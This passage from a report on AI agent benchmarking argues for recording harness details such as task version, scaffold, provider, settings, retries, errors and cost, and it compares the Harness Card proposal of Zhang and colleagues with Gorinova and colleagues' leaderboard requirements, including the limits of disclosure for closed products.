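|---|---|---|
| Task version | orders-count 1.2, with a hash of its files | Whether two systems had the same task and scorer |
| Harness revision | Commit 8f3a1c | Whether the run came before or after a repair |
| Scaffold | shell_loop 0.4, with a link to the code | Which prompts, tools and control loop the model had |
| Model identifier | model-a-2026-08-14 | Which release answered |
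| Provider | Developer's own API, September 3, 2026 | Whether hosting could explain a difference |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, high effort, up to 32,000 tokens per reply | Whether the model had room to reason |
| Limits | 50 model calls and 30 minutes per attempt | When an unfinished attempt had to stop |
| Retries | Up to three per failed call, 12 used in total | How unreliable the connection was |
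| Errors | Four attempts ended in server errors and counted as wrong | How much of the score is due to infrastructure |
| Cost | $38.20, with input, cached and output tokens | Whether the result is worth its price |

A hash is a short code calculated from the contents of files. Changing even one character gives a different hash, so comparing hashes can reveal an unannounced edit.

The harness should fill in the record automatically, because people forget exceptions they made weeks earlier. It should save both the settings the evaluator requested and the settings that reached the model. These can differ, as they did when Amazon Bedrock never received the effort setting for gpt-oss.

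Results from Harbor-Index show why evaluation records should include the provider and any errors. The three highest-scoring models ran through their developers' APIs and timed out in 18.7% of attempts, while the other six ran through OpenRouter and timed out in 36.7%. The difference could be due to weaker models taking longer to solve problems or to slower hosting, and the timeout rates alone can't distinguish between them. Recording response times and retries would help.

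Token counts are just as important for interpreting cost. A full run with GLM 5.2 cost about $205 in Claude Code and $52 in Terminus-2. Shi and colleagues warn that poor caching through OpenRouter can inflate the Claude Code figures for models like GLM 5.2, so a reader who sees only the two prices might attribute the whole difference to the scaffold.

### Two proposals for disclosure

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every agent benchmark submission include a "Harness Card". The paper uses "harness" mainly for what this report calls a scaffold, along with its runtime. The card has more than 40 items in seven groups: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The items include network access, how the scaffold shortens old messages, when it retries a tool and which actions need human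 approval.

To support the proposal, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. Scores were 8.5 to 13 points higher with the most elaborate scaffold than with the simplest, while models using the same scaffold were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. The researchers chose models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and compared a deliberately bare scaffold with a full one, so the experiment was likely to make scaffolds look important.

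They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. Disclosure is justified even without those reversals, because a scaffold effect of eight points is enough to mislead someone comparing models with similar scores.

The card would help a reader find differences between two scaffolds without studying their code, but it has no fields for the task version, harness revision, model identifier, provider or cost. Zhang and colleagues report some of this separately for their own experiment, including a limit of 4,096 output tokens for all three models. Their example card omits that limit, although it could matter a great deal for a reasoning model.

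An entry such as "summarize old steps" can also describe many different programs. If the scaffold is open source, a link to the exact revision is more precise than the card, which then serves mainly as a guide to the code.

Disclosure can't show which of several differences caused a gap in scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend running at least two models in at least two scaffolds with everything else fixed. This is a sound minimum, as long as each model-scaffold pair runs more than once. They also propose new measures based on the logs, such as how often an agent recovers from an error within a few steps. They didn't calculate these for their own experiment, so it isn't clear how well the measures work or how much effort they take to calculate.

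Gorinova and colleagues ask for much less than the 40 items on a Harness Card. Leaderboards would require each submission to report the model, scaffold version, environment hash and dataset version, and to include at least one experiment that changes something other than the model and compares the result with a fixed baseline. A leaderboard could reject incomplete entries automatically, which would be much harder with a Harness Card.

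Their list identifies versions, which the card largely leaves out, but lacks settings, limits, retries and the provider. Omitting settings is odd because the same paper warns that changing a model's reasoning effort can change its output even when the model name and scaffold stay the same.

Gorinova and colleagues support their case with nine Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6, each using a different organisation's scaffold. The scores range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode. The scaffold probably explains much of this range, but they don't give the effort level for each entry, so it is unclear how much. The four required facts would not be enough to determine this either.

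Leaderboards could combine the strengths of both proposals by requiring a short run record that the harness produces, and asking for a Harness Card when the scaffold's code isn't public. The extra experiment is harder to require from everyone, since it could double the cost of a submission. A small team could run it on a random subset of the benchmark and report the larger uncertainty.

### What closed products can't disclose

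Neither paper explains how its proposal would apply to a closed product, where the evaluator can't inspect all the code and the company may not want to reveal it. Zhang and colleagues note that companies have strong reasons to compete through their scaffolds, which the card would describe.

Outsiders can still record the product's version, the date and the options they chose. If the model calls pass through a proxy such as Inspect's, they can also save the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the token counts. They can't see what happens on the company's servers, which may include hidden reasoning, safety filters, automatic summaries and changes to the model. They also can't record the reasoning budgets that OpenAI doesn't disclose.

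A record should mark details a company withholds as "not disclosed" instead of leaving them blank. A blank could mean that the product has no safety filter, that the evaluator forgot to check, or that the company refused to answer. The company may have good reasons to keep some details private, since a full description of a safety filter could help people evade it. An outside auditor could inspect those details in confidence and check whether the tested system matched the one on sale.

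Evaluators can also rerun a small, fixed set of tasks at regular intervals. A sudden drop or rise in scores would suggest that the company had changed something, even if it announced no new version. This check would catch only fairly large changes and would not identify the cause. But evaluators would know to rerun the systems they want to compare before adding new results to the old series.
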